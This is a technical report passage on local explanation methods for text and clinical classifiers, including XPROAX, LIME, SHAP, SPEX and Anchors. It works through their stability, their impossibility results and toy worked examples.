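State, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2023) report in *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars* that XSPELLS beat LIME on three datasets in fidelity, usefulness and other measures, and was about as stable.

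A rival group got much worse results from XSPELLS. In *XPROAX*, Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021) used it to explain why a neural network had classified the product-review title "excellent sta for beginning french students" as positive. The counter-examples included "lousy range only" and "nice bra but", from which it is hard to learn anything about the original title. They blame random sampling, because a row of 128 numbers can be changed in so many directions that few random changes produce relevant text.

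Their own method, XPROAX, uses real texts from the other class as landmarks, in much the same spirit as the search for a boundary point in tabular data. Its autoencoder learns from 200,000 unlabelled texts of the same kind. For each explanation, XPROAX then

1. selects the 25 most similar real texts that the original model puts in the opposite class;
2. draws two of them at random, decodes points along the line between them, and keeps those that the model still puts in the opposite class;
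3. decodes points along the line from each of these to the input, and adds them to the neighbourhood;
4. replaces the landmarks with the closest opposite-class points found so far, and repeats until it finds no closer ones or reaches a limit;
5. keeps the nearest texts from each class and fits a weighted linear surrogate to the words they contain.

Because the neighbours contain new words, the explanation can give weights to words that the input lacks. This helped with the restaurant review "fries are n't worth coming back", which a random forest misclassified as positive. LIME and XPROAX both attributed the error to "worth". XPROAX also gave a strong negative weight to "not", which isn't in the review, and replacing "n't" with "not" reversed the prediction. The model could handle "not" but ignored "n't", which LIME could not have found by deleting words.

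The neighbourhood also changes what a weight means. In "horrible food", LIME compares "horrible" with its absence, whereas XPROAX compares it with the words that positive reviews have in its place. The neural network classified this text as negative with near-total confidence, but LIME gave "horrible" a weight of 0.04 and XPROAX gave it 0.45. LIME's weight may be low because the network scored the shortened texts as negative too. Cai and colleagues suspect instead that a two-word text provides LIME with too few versions, but four versions are enough to fit two weights and an intercept.

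Cai and colleagues tested the explanations by editing each text as its explanation suggested, deleting words that supported the prediction and inserting words that opposed it, then measuring how far the model's confidence fell. Across two datasets and two classifiers, the average fall was 0.51 to 0.83 for XPROAX, 0.21 to 0.56 for LIME and 0.05 to 0.13 for XSPELLS. Deleting random words and inserting a random word of strong opposite sentiment produced a fall of 0.14 to 0.29, so XSPELLS did worse than edits made without an explanation. The test favours XPROAX, as its developers partly concede, because LIME has no outside words to insert. It also disadvantages XSPELLS, which produces word frequencies rather than weights.

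In their 2023 follow-up, Cai and colleagues measured how well each surrogate reproduced the original model's labels. XSPELLS scored a perfect 1.000, because a deep enough decision tree can separate any set of samples, but its explanations were again the least useful for editing.

XPROAX still discards word order. The generator produces whole sentences for the original model to classify, but the surrogate receives only the set of words in each. Cai and colleagues accept this loss so that they can use a simple linear fit.

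The explanation also depends on the generator. When Cai and colleagues swapped their autoencoder for an older type that reconstructs its inputs poorly, the average fall in confidence shrank from 0.567 to 0.332 on product reviews. For the input "stay the hell away from this book", the neighbours included "where is jamie lee s a?". A user who sees only the final word weights could not tell that the neighbours were this poor.

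This worry led to XPROB, a method without a neural generator. It starts from similar real texts of the opposite class and adds the input's words to them one by one. It uses counts from a collection of real texts to find where each word best fits the words before and after it, and it penalizes overwriting long stretches. The results can be clumsy, such as "desserts were the very bland". But in the editing test, XPROB did about as well as the generator-based version, and it took about a second per explanation instead of 4 to 17. LIME took at most about a tenth of a second.

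We can infer little about clinical notes from these results. The restaurant reviews had at most 16 words, the product data consisted only of titles, and Cai and colleagues expect generation to become harder as texts get longer. A generator for discharge summaries would also have to keep the diagnosis, test results and treatment consistent with each other, which matters less in a short restaurant review.

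### Why two explanations of one prediction differ

An explanation can change because of the random sample, where the displayed list stops, or changes to the text's wording. These causes often act together.

For a long text, LIME's 5,000 samples are a tiny fraction of all possible versions, so every weight carries some random error. Suppose that trying every version would give the sixth- and seventh-ranked words weights of 0.050 and 0.048, and that sampling adds an independent error of about 0.005 to each. The two words would swap places in roughly two runs out of five. If the display shows only six words, its last entry would keep changing even though the weights barely move. Taking four times as many samples halves the error, but the words would still swap in more than a quarter of runs. Fixing the random seed makes the software return the same list every time but does not reduce the error.

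In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) call this variation on identical documents LIME's inherent instability and say it can be substantial. They mainly study rewording, searching for small changes to the text that change the explanation but not the predicted class. The search tries replacing one word after another with words of similar meaning and keeps the replacement that changes the explanation most.

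In one example, a patient describes headaches with nausea and sensitivity to light and sound. "Headaches" had a weight of 2.80, and the next five words had weights between 0.21 and 0.30. Changing "pain relievers" to "agony relievers" left "headaches" in first place, but "tried" and "vomiting" dropped out of the top six. This looks like a change in order among words with nearly equal weights, and a reader who saw the weights would have reason to give it little importance. The result for a message about dogs and tennis is more troubling. Changing "play tennis" to "toy tennis" moved "tennis" from seventh place, with a weight of 0.04, to first, with 3.04.

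These searches look for the worst case, so they don't show how often an ordinary rewording would change an explanation. Some replacements also change the meaning, such as "agony relievers" and "toy tennis". The model's probability can change even when the predicted class stays the same. If a rewording lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the explanation should change, and the instability comes from the original model. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can also exploit these weaknesses deliberately to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

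Cai and colleagues ran a milder test in their 2023 paper. They put 20 adjectives and 10 nouns into five sentence patterns, such as "very fresh bread" and "the bread is fresh", and checked whether the two words kept similar weights across the patterns. The classifier's predictions hardly varied. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, XPROB scored 0.888, LIME 0.819 and the generator-based successor to XPROAX 0.776. The 2021 paper had called XPROAX more stable than LIME based on a few hand-picked phrases, but in this larger test its successor was less stable than LIME. Realistic neighbours evidently don't guarantee stable weights, and the researchers think the variety of the generated texts caused the instability.

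Stability alone isn't evidence of quality, because a method that returned the same list for every input would be perfectly stable. ABELE, an image-explanation method adapted to text, came second for stability with 0.863, but its five example texts for the review "i love this story" were all the same garbled sentence about a CD.

### How the similarity measure alters the verdict

Whether an explanation counts as unstable also depends on how the researcher compares the two ranked word lists. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) changed "a lot" to "a lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in an example where a patient reports heartburn and choking. In the new explanation, "heartburn" stayed first, "eat" and "choking" swapped places, and "puked" replaced "vomit". The two explanations were 90% similar by one measure and 10%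 similar by another.

They then ran the rewording search with nine measures on LIME explanations of DistilBERT, a compact neural text classifier. In one of the two datasets, the classifier predicted a diagnosis from symptom descriptions averaging 29 words. A search succeeded if it pushed the similarity below a set threshold. They also tried giving partial credit when a word's replacement had a similar meaning, so that "puked" would count as nearly the same entry as "vomit". The table shows the share of searches that succeeded on the symptom descriptions at a 50% threshold.

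| Measure | What it compares | Success rate | With credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau distance, as defined in the study | Whether each position holds the same word | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | Shared words, ignoring order | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | How far each word has moved | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, parameter 0.5 | Shared words, with heavy emphasis on the top | 24% | 24% |
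| Rank-biased overlap, parameter 0.9 | Shared words, with mild emphasis on the top | 8% | 0% |

A Jaccard index that accounts for the words' weights gave 2%. So, depending on the measure, the same explainer, classifier and dataset could support a claim that LIME nearly always fails or hardly ever does. Burger and colleagues conclude that several common measures exaggerate instability, and favour rank-biased overlap.

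The poor performance of Kendall's measure seems to come from the paper's definition of it. The usual version counts pairs of words whose order has reversed. The paper's version counts positions at which the two lists differ, so moving the last of six words to the top changes every position and gives a similarity of zero. Under the usual version, 10 of the 15 pairs would still be in order.

The 24% for rank-biased overlap is probably the most informative figure in the table. With the parameter at 0.5, two lists that agree on the first word score at least 0.69, even if they share nothing else, so every success at the 50% threshold must have changed the first word. For about a quarter of the symptom descriptions, the search therefore found a rewording that kept the diagnosis but changed the word that LIME ranked highest. Giving credit for synonyms left the figure at 24%, which suggests that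 most of these changes did more than replace the top word with a synonym.

The study doesn't separate this from LIME's variation on unchanged text. Separating the two would require running LIME repeatedly on each original description and counting how often the similarity falls below the same threshold by chance. Burger and colleagues also meant to include film reviews, but estimated that the search would take about 125 days on one graphics processor. Their results therefore cover only texts of a few dozen words, far shorter than a discharge summary.

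## Fitting a weighted list of words or measurements: LIME and SHAP

Once the original model has scored the altered inputs, the explainer turns those scores into one weight per unit. LIME and SHAP both use a surrogate of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M,

where M is the number of units, each z is 1 if its unit is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the intercept and the other φs are the weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods share this form. It has no term for an interaction, so the effect of any interaction in the original model must go into the single-unit weights or into the surrogate's error. LIME and SHAP handle it differently.

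### LIME's objective and procedure

Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME's explanation as the surrogate that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

Here f(z) is the original model's output for z, an altered version of the input, and π(z) is the weight z gets for its closeness to the original input. The first term is a weighted squared error. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. For text, it limits the list to K words because it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more.

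Finding the best K words exactly would be impractical, so LIME approximates the solution. After scoring its 5,000 randomly shortened versions of the text, it selects K words with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero, and then fits those words' weights by weighted least squares.

In the last step, the software adds a small penalty on large weights (ridge regression). Mardaoui and Garreau treat this penalty as negligible for texts of a few dozen words. Querying the original model takes most of the computing time. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

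### Fitting the running example

The toy model from the start of the report returns 1 if a note contains "infection" and does not contain "no". If we give all four versions of the note "no infection" equal weight, least squares gives an intercept of 0.25, a weight of +0.5 for "infection" and a weight of −0.5 for "no".

The signs of the weights are sensible, but the surrogate is wrong by 0.25 on every version. For example, it gives the intact note 0.25, where the model gives 0. Its R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that it reproduces, is 2/3. The remaining third is due to the interaction between the two words. Adding a term that equals 1 when both words are present makes the fit exact, with weights of +1 for "infection", 0 for "no" and −1 for the pair.

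Default LIME samples differently. It always deletes at least one word and makes every number of deletions equally likely, so for a two-word note half of its samples are empty and the rest contain a single word. If we weight those samples equally and ignore the ridge penalty, the fit gives "infection" +1 and "no" 0. This fit matches the model on every sample but is badly wrong about the intact note, which it scores 1. The usual distance weights give 2,500 empty notes less total weight than one intact note, so the ridge penalty starts to affect the result, and LIME's defaults are evidently poorly suited to two-word notes.

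### Shapley values and local accuracy

SHAP takes its weights from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The weight of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other units, |S| is the size of the set, and f(S) is the model's output when only the units in S are present. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives an equivalent and more intuitive version: add the units one at a time, record how much the output changes when unit i arrives, and average over all possible orders.

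The two words in the running example can be added in only two orders. If "infection" is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and "no" then lowers it to 0. If "no" is added first, neither word changes the output. Averaging each word's effect over the two orders gives +0.5 for "infection" and −0.5 for "no", the same weights as under least squares. With the empty note as the baseline, the intercept is 0 and the weights sum to the prediction, 0.

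This property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, requires the surrogate to match the original model on the input it explains. They also require missingness, meaning that an absent unit gets no weight, and consistency, meaning that a unit's weight must not fall if the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much as before in every context. Shapley values are the only weights that satisfy all three. This is a strong reason to prefer them if the explanation has to be a list of single-unit weights, but not a reason to think such a list is adequate.

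The table compares the two surrogates on all four versions.

| Version of the note | Original model | Least squares, equal weights | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| no infection | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| infection | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| no | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The Shapley surrogate is exact for the intact and the empty note, but its error on each one-word version is 0.5. Its R-squared over the four versions is 1/3, half that of least squares, even though the word weights are identical. Local accuracy guarantees an exact match for only one input, and here it worsens the overall fit to the others.

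Both lists also mislead a reader about how the score would change if the note changed. Deleting "infection" from this note has no effect, because the score is already 0, but its weight of +0.5 suggests that the score would fall. Deleting "no" raises the score by 1, twice what its weight suggests. These mismatches arise because each weight is an average over cases where the word matters a great deal and cases where it doesn't matter at all.

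In 2021 Kumar and colleagues proposed Shapley residuals to expose this kind of averaging. A unit's residual is zero if adding the unit has the same effect whatever else is present, and it is larger the more that effect varies. In the running example both words have non-zero residuals, which would show a reader that neither word has a constant effect of 0.5.

### KernelSHAP, missing measurements and TreeSHAP

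The number of sets S doubles with each additional unit, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. KernelSHAP instead recovers Shapley values from a weighted regression much like LIME's. A version that keeps k of the M units gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from M. The formula gives infinite weight to the intact input and to the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match both. With ten units, a version that keeps one or nine of them gets a weight of 0.1, and one that keeps five gets about 0.0014. LIME's weights, in contrast, always fall as more units disappear. KernelSHAP therefore pays close attention to nearly empty inputs, which LIME's default weights almost ignore. In practice it also works from a sample of versions, so its weights carry sampling error too.

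SHAP needs a way to represent missing measurements, since most models can't run if an input such as potassium or heart rate is left blank. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known values in S. This average is hard to estimate, so KernelSHAP usually assumes that the measurements are independent and fills the gaps with values from other patients, whether or not they fit the known ones.

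The two versions can disagree about which measurements matter. Suppose urea and creatinine are both high in half of patients and both normal in the other half, and a model returns 1 if urea is high and 0 otherwise, ignoring creatinine. For a patient with high values, the original definition gives each test a weight of 0.25, because knowing the creatinine reveals the urea. Under the independence assumption, urea gets 0.5 and creatinine gets 0. The second answer describes the model better, but computing it requires running the model on high urea with normal creatinine, a combination that no patient in these data has.

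For a linear model with independent measurements, SHAP's weight for a measurement is the model's coefficient for it times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Creatinine therefore gets a weight of 0 for a patient whose creatinine is exactly average, however steeply the model's output rises with creatinine.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) mentions TreeSHAP, a later extension for models built from decision trees. A tree's output depends only on the measurements it tests between its root and a leaf, so TreeSHAP can calculate the required averages from the branches and add them up over all the trees, without sampling subsets. This removes the sampling noise, but every measurement still gets a single number, so an interaction between age and blood pressure is still included in their two weights rather than shown separately.

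### What LIME's weights approach with enough samples

LIME's random error shrinks as the number of samples grows, and Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the values that its weights approach. Their analysis covers the default text software apart from the selection of K words. If the distance weights are nearly equal and the text is long, the limit for word j is roughly

3 · (average output when word j is kept) − (3/d) · (sum of the same average over all d distinct words),

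in the version that Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, use. A word gets a large weight if the model's output is much higher when the word is present than it is for a typical word.

Suppose "no" and "infection" are part of a long note, and the toy model ignores the other words. The formula gives +0.5 for "infection", −0.5 for "no" and approximately 0 for everything else. So when the note is long enough, LIME's own sampling gives the same weights as the four-row table. The R-squared over LIME's samples is 0.6, and the unexplained 40% of the variance is again due to the interaction between the two words.

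The theory gives LIME some support on simple models. If a model returns 1 only when p particular words are all present, each of them gets a weight of about 6 / [(p + 1)(p + 2)]. The weight is 1 for a single word, 0.5 each for two and 0.3 each for three, and irrelevant words get almost no weight. The limit weights for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate weights. For the small decision tree that looks for "food", or for "about" and "everything" together, this gives about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others.

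For a linear model of TF-IDF scores, which are higher for words that occur often in the text but are rare elsewhere, the limit is about 1.36 times the product of the word's coefficient and its score. The weights are therefore inflated, but their ranking is right. The inflation arises because the software rescales the scores after each deletion, which raises the scores of the remaining words.

The number of samples sufficient to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes an exponential factor of about 10⁶⁹ at the default kernel width, which makes it far too large to run. In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, far fewer samples were enough, and 100 default runs on a 35-word review gave weights close to the predicted ones. But those experiments used simple models and short texts, and the theorem can't be used to show that 5,000 samples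 are enough for a discharge summary.

Lopardo and colleagues extended the analysis to a small neural network with a single attention layer, which combines the words of a text in proportions that the network calculates for each input. They studied the variant of LIME that replaces a removed word with a placeholder. A word's weight then depends on the difference between its contribution and the one the placeholder would make in the same position. If the two contributions are equal, the weight is close to zero, even if the word contributes a lot. They therefore recommend choosing the placeholder carefully. Current classifiers have many layers and further non-linear steps, so the formula may not apply to them.

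### Settings that make an important feature disappear

The kernel width can change the sign of a weight as well as its size. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" has a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, though the model and the text are the same. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and don't find the default satisfactory.

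Garreau and von Luxburg found a more serious failure for numeric data. They ran LIME on the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignores the other eight measurements in the data. At a width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a weight of 11.4 and x₂ a weight of −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. At a width of 0.53, x₂ got a weight of 0, so it dropped out of the explanation.

This happens because LIME compares samples inside the patient's bin with samples outside it. Suppose risk rises steadily with potassium and the patient's value lies in a middle bin. Some samples outside the bin have higher potassium and higher risk, and others have lower potassium and lower risk. If the distance weights happen to balance the two groups, the average risk outside the bin equals the average inside, and LIME assigns potassium no effect. Changing the width shifts this balance, so potassium can appear in the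 explanation at some widths and not at others.

Garreau and von Luxburg also showed that the surrogate's output for the explained case generally differs from the model's, even when the model is linear and LIME has plenty of samples, because binning prevents the surrogate from following a straight line. Their proofs assume normally distributed samples and no ridge penalty, and they measure distance on the raw values, whereas the default software measures it on the binned ones. The results therefore show that a feature can disappear from an explanation, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Rerunning an explanation at several kernel widths is an easy way to check for missing features.

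### Impossibility results

Better settings can't fix every problem. Consider a second toy model, which returns 0 only if a note contains "no" without "infection", and 1 otherwise. For "no infection", its Shapley weights are again +0.5 for "infection" and −0.5 for "no". But deleting "infection" changes this model's output from 1 to 0 and deleting "no" has no effect, whereas in the first model only deleting "no" changes the output. A reader who sees only the two weights can't tell which word to delete to change the output.

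Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for methods with two properties:

- completeness: the weights sum to the difference between the prediction and the average output over a baseline, such as the training data;
- linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's weight depends only on its own function.

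SHAP has both, and so does integrated gradients. The theorem concerns a user who sees one feature's weight and wants to know how the model behaves as that feature changes near the patient's value, such as whether the risk rises or falls. For any rule that answers from the weights, consider the sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of correct answers in the two cases. In the worst case over the possible models, they add up to at most 1, the total a coin toss achieves.

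The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the patient fixed and changes the function far away. Because completeness makes the weight depend on the average output over the whole baseline, these distant changes can give the weight any value.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the patient's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. It does not cover words that are only present or absent, although the same confusion arises for them in the two toy models.

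A trained model may behave better than the worst case over all possible models. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies to this objection. The first uses a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. At x = 1, the sign of the weight disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time, provided the baseline values average zero and their nth powers average between 1/2 and 1. For example, if the curve is x² − x and the baseline is split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the output at 1 is 0 and the average output over the baseline is 0.64. The weight is therefore −0.64, even though the curve is rising at that point.

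They also reply with an experiment. They trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the explanations' weights predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance. LIME, which is not complete, and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

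I think SHAP measures something different from what many users want to know. It correctly divides the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs, but it is a mistake to treat the shares as predictions of what would happen if a measurement changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example, a clinical-trial analysis that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival comparison. They advise deciding what the user wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether "infection" matters in this note, we can delete it and see how the score changes.

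Two other impossibility results come from correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature weights fail for some extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features. The paper contrasts this with Bilodeau and colleagues' result, which relies on more complicated functions, and shows that weights for groups of features can succeed where single-feature weights fail. For the toy model, a weight of +1 for "infection" and a group weight of −1 for "no" and "infection" together would work.

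*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers how retraining a model affects its feature rankings. Two equally accurate risk models might rely on different correlated features, one on urea and the other on creatinine. If a hospital replaces one model with the other, the ranking must either change or misdescribe at least one of them. The paper proposes averaging the weights over many models and not ranking features within a correlated group. This may suit a researcher studying the disease, but a clinician who wants to know why the installed model flagged a patient needs that model's weights, even if the next version would have different ones.

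### Reporting interactions

An explanation can also report the interactions. The toy model then has a short and complete explanation: "infection" +1, "no" and "infection" together −1. But the important combinations are hard to find. A text with 35 distinct words has 595 pairs and 6,545 triples, and one with 1,000 has about 166 million triples. Methods that enumerate every combination have mostly been limited to around 20 units.

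*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to about 1,000 units by assuming that only a few combinations matter. Its running example is the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one weight per word give "never" and "fails" positive weights, although both words are usually negative. SPEX reports that the two words act together.

SPEX writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of words. Each term switches sign according to whether the number of masked words in its set is odd or even. For the toy model, three terms vary, one for each word and one for the pair. They are equal in size, which is another way to see why single-word weights capture two thirds of the variation. To find the large terms in a longer text, SPEX

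1. masks words in planned patterns, which sort all the terms into 256 groups and reveal only the total of each group;
2. repeats the queries with systematic changes to the patterns, which flip the sign of each term in a way that identifies its words;
3. reads off the words in groups that contain a single large term, using an error-correcting code so that small disturbances don't spoil the result;
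4. subtracts the terms it has found and tries the remaining groups again.

SPEX does this with three independent groupings. It needs roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) queries for n units, or about 27,000 for 128 sentences and 38,000 for 1,000 words, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. The number of queries grows slowly with text length but is high even for short texts, which is especially a problem if each query goes to a large language model.

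Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets with a small Llama model. For long inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods with single-unit weights. They call this measure faithfulness, but it is score fidelity, since it is the R-squared over randomly masked inputs. Nearly every random mask of a 1,000-word text hides about half the words, so good agreement on these masked texts is little evidence of agreement after small changes to the intact text. A more relevant test started from the intact text and masked the units that each method ranked as most influential. SPEX again beat the single-unit methods on long inputs.

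In one dataset, human annotators had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. In an example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was among exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how much such comparisons can prove, because the annotators marked only the passages, not how they combine. It also notes that SPEX's tests cover only a handful of datasets.

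Interactions can be hard to read even when they are correct. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was recalling the original puzzle. That seems plausible, but it is their interpretation of the four words, not part of SPEX's output. The raw odd-or-even terms are even harder to read. Software can convert them into statements about words occurring together, but this can amplify small errors.

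Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand is slow, that SPEX may need too many queries for many uses, and that it can fail if a model depends on many combinations at once. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up, aims to reduce the queries. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* reports similar faithfulness with a tenth of the model calls for this line of work. At that rate, a 1,000-word text would need about 4,000 queries, fewer than LIME uses by default. The number of queries would then be a weak argument against reporting interactions, and the main obstacle would be how many interactions a busy reader can take in.

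### Showing only the top few weights

Shortening the list loses more information, in different ways for LIME and SHAP. SHAP calculates all the weights, but the display hides the small ones. The baseline and the visible weights then no longer add up to the prediction, so the displayed list lacks the local accuracy of the full list. A reader can measure the gap by subtracting the baseline and the visible weights from the model's output.

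LIME chooses its K words and then fits the surrogate again with only those words, which changes their weights. Suppose ten words in a long text each add 0.1 to the score. LIME deletes many words in some samples and few in others, so a sample that keeps one of these ten words tends to keep the others too. If LIME shows only one word and all samples count equally, the refitted weight of that word is about 0.4, four times its real effect. If it shows five, each gets about 0.17. The weights of the visible words now include part of the hidden words' effects, and the list doesn't show this.

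For the toy model, cutting the list to one word lowers the R-squared over the four versions from 2/3 to 1/3, whichever word is removed. If "infection" remains, at +0.5, a clinician looking at "no infection" would see evidence for sepsis but not the word that cancelled it.

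## Finding a short rule for one prediction: Anchors, decision-tree rules and FRED

A rule names a condition under which the original model keeps its prediction, such as "if the note contains 'no', the model predicts no sepsis". Unlike a weighted list, it doesn't average a word's effect over different contexts. But it leaves out how much each word contributes and gives no information about inputs that don't meet the condition.

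Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed such rules in *Anchors* partly to fix a weakness in LIME, which they had published two years earlier. In a text containing "not bad", LIME gave "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a text containing "not good" would misjudge the model's behaviour, and LIME's list of word weights doesn't show that the weight may not apply there. The corresponding rules link "not" and "bad" together to a positive prediction, and "not" and "good" together to a negative one. Each rule applies only to texts that contain both of its words.

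### Precision and coverage

An anchor is a small set of input units that keeps the prediction the same with high probability when the other units change. Its precision is the share of altered inputs containing the anchor that keep the original predicted class. Its coverage is the share of inputs that contain the anchor.

The default software looks for the shortest set of words A that satisfies

precision(A) ≥ 1 − ε,

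with ε = 0.05. The original paper instead looks for the anchor with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, explain that the software minimises length because coverage is costly to compute and shorter anchors tend to cover more.

Coverage also depends on which inputs the analyst counts. Ribeiro and colleagues count altered versions of the input, while Lopardo and colleagues count real documents. If each word occurs once and has a 50% chance of being deleted, a one-word anchor covers half of the altered versions and a two-word anchor covers a quarter, whatever the words are. "No" and "cystoscopy" would both have a coverage of 0.5, although far more hospital notes contain "no", so measuring how widely a rule applies requires counting real notes.

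Precision depends on the predicted class and not on the score, so an anchor can hide large changes in the model's confidence.

### The rule for "no infection"

The toy model returns 1 only if a note contains "infection" and does not contain "no", so it predicts "not septic" for "no infection". To find the anchor, we keep the words in each candidate rule and delete each remaining word with probability one half.

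| Words the rule keeps | Equally likely versions | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | no infection; infection; no; (empty) | 0.75 |
| "infection" | no infection; infection | 0.5 |
| "no" | no infection; no | 1 |
| "no" and "infection" | no infection | 1 |

The anchor is "no", the shortest rule that reaches a precision of 0.95. The table shows that adding a word to a rule can lower its precision, because keeping "infection" excludes two of the versions in which the model did not predict sepsis.

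This rule holds for every possible note given to the toy model, but it omits what "no" negated. A better classifier that worked out what each "no" refers to could give the same four outputs for this note and therefore have the same anchor. On "no fever, wound infection", the toy model would return 0 and the better classifier would return 1. The rule would therefore be wrong about the better classifier on that second note, and a reader couldn't tell from the anchor which model they have.

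Two correct anchors can also contradict each other. The toy model predicts sepsis for the note "wound infection", and the anchor is "infection", with a precision of 1. The note "no infection" contains both this anchor and the anchor "no", which lead to opposite predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely and suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. A higher threshold wouldn't help here, since both rules already have perfect precision. The conflict arises because deleting words from "wound infection" never produces a note containing "no". A rule that could also require a word to be absent would resolve the conflict, and Lopardo and colleagues mention a 2020 extension by Delaunay and colleagues that allows such rules.

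### Sampling and searching

For longer texts, Anchors estimates precision from samples. To make each sample, it copies the text, keeps the candidate's words, and replaces each remaining word with a fixed placeholder with probability 1/2. It makes this choice separately for each occurrence of a word, whereas LIME removes all occurrences at once.

The 2018 paper describes a different procedure, which replaces words with similar ones that are the same part of speech. Lopardo and colleagues found that the official software doesn't offer this. The software can use the language model BERT to fill the gaps instead of leaving unrealistic placeholder text, but in their test on 50 restaurant reviews, using BERT was ten times slower and gave longer anchors.

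The number of possible anchors doubles with each additional word, so the original paper uses an approximate method called beam search. It starts from the empty rule and then

1. extends each current rule by one word, in every possible way;
2. estimates the precision of the extended rules and keeps the ten best;
3. checks which of these very probably exceed the required precision, and remembers the one with the highest coverage;
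4. repeats with the ten rules, discarding any whose coverage is no better than that of the best anchor found so far.

In step 2, the search concentrates its samples on rules that are hard to tell apart. It compares a low estimate for a leading rule with a high estimate for its closest competitor, and keeps sampling until the high estimate exceeds the low one by at most 0.1. This avoids many queries to the original model, but the search may discard a rule that is slightly better than the ones it keeps. A different random sample can then lead to a different anchor.

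### How well people can use anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on tabular data on income, reoffending and loans, with three kinds of model for each. When an anchor applied to a row that the search had not used, its prediction matched the model's 93.4% to 99.7% of the time, averaged over the anchors for each model. But the average anchor applied to only 1.1% to 28.6% of the rows. When LIME's weights were applied to every row, however far from the one being explained, their prediction matched the model's 65.7% to 81.0% of the time.

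They also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what a model would do, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On the income data, students who had seen one anchor answered 43% of the questions and got all of them right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89% and got 68% of those right. LIME users therefore answered about 61% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for anchor users, but they were confidently wrong on about 28%.

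After a second explanation, the difference on the income data disappeared, with 87.4% correct for anchors and 89.9% for LIME. On the reoffending data, the methods were level after one explanation, but anchors led by 95.8% to 72.9% after two. These results give reasonable support to the claim that people can tell when an anchor applies. They are weaker evidence that anchors always lead to better predictions, and the participants were not clinicians reading long notes.

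### What Anchors finds on models whose workings are known

Lopardo and colleagues worked out which anchors the method should return for simple text classifiers. They assume the search examines every set of words, keeps the shortest ones that are precise enough, and picks the most precise of those, breaking ties at random. The classifiers have two classes and receive TF-IDF scores, so they can't use word order. The placeholder isn't in their vocabulary, so replacing a word with it has the same effect as deleting the word.

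Under these assumptions, words that the model ignores never appear in the anchor, because dropping such a word shortens the rule without changing its precision. However, their definition requires an anchor to contain at least one word. For the note "patient stable", the toy model returns 0 whichever words we delete, so either word alone has perfect precision even though the model uses neither. A model for a rare condition such as sepsis could make many predictions of this kind, and the sensible anchor for them is empty.

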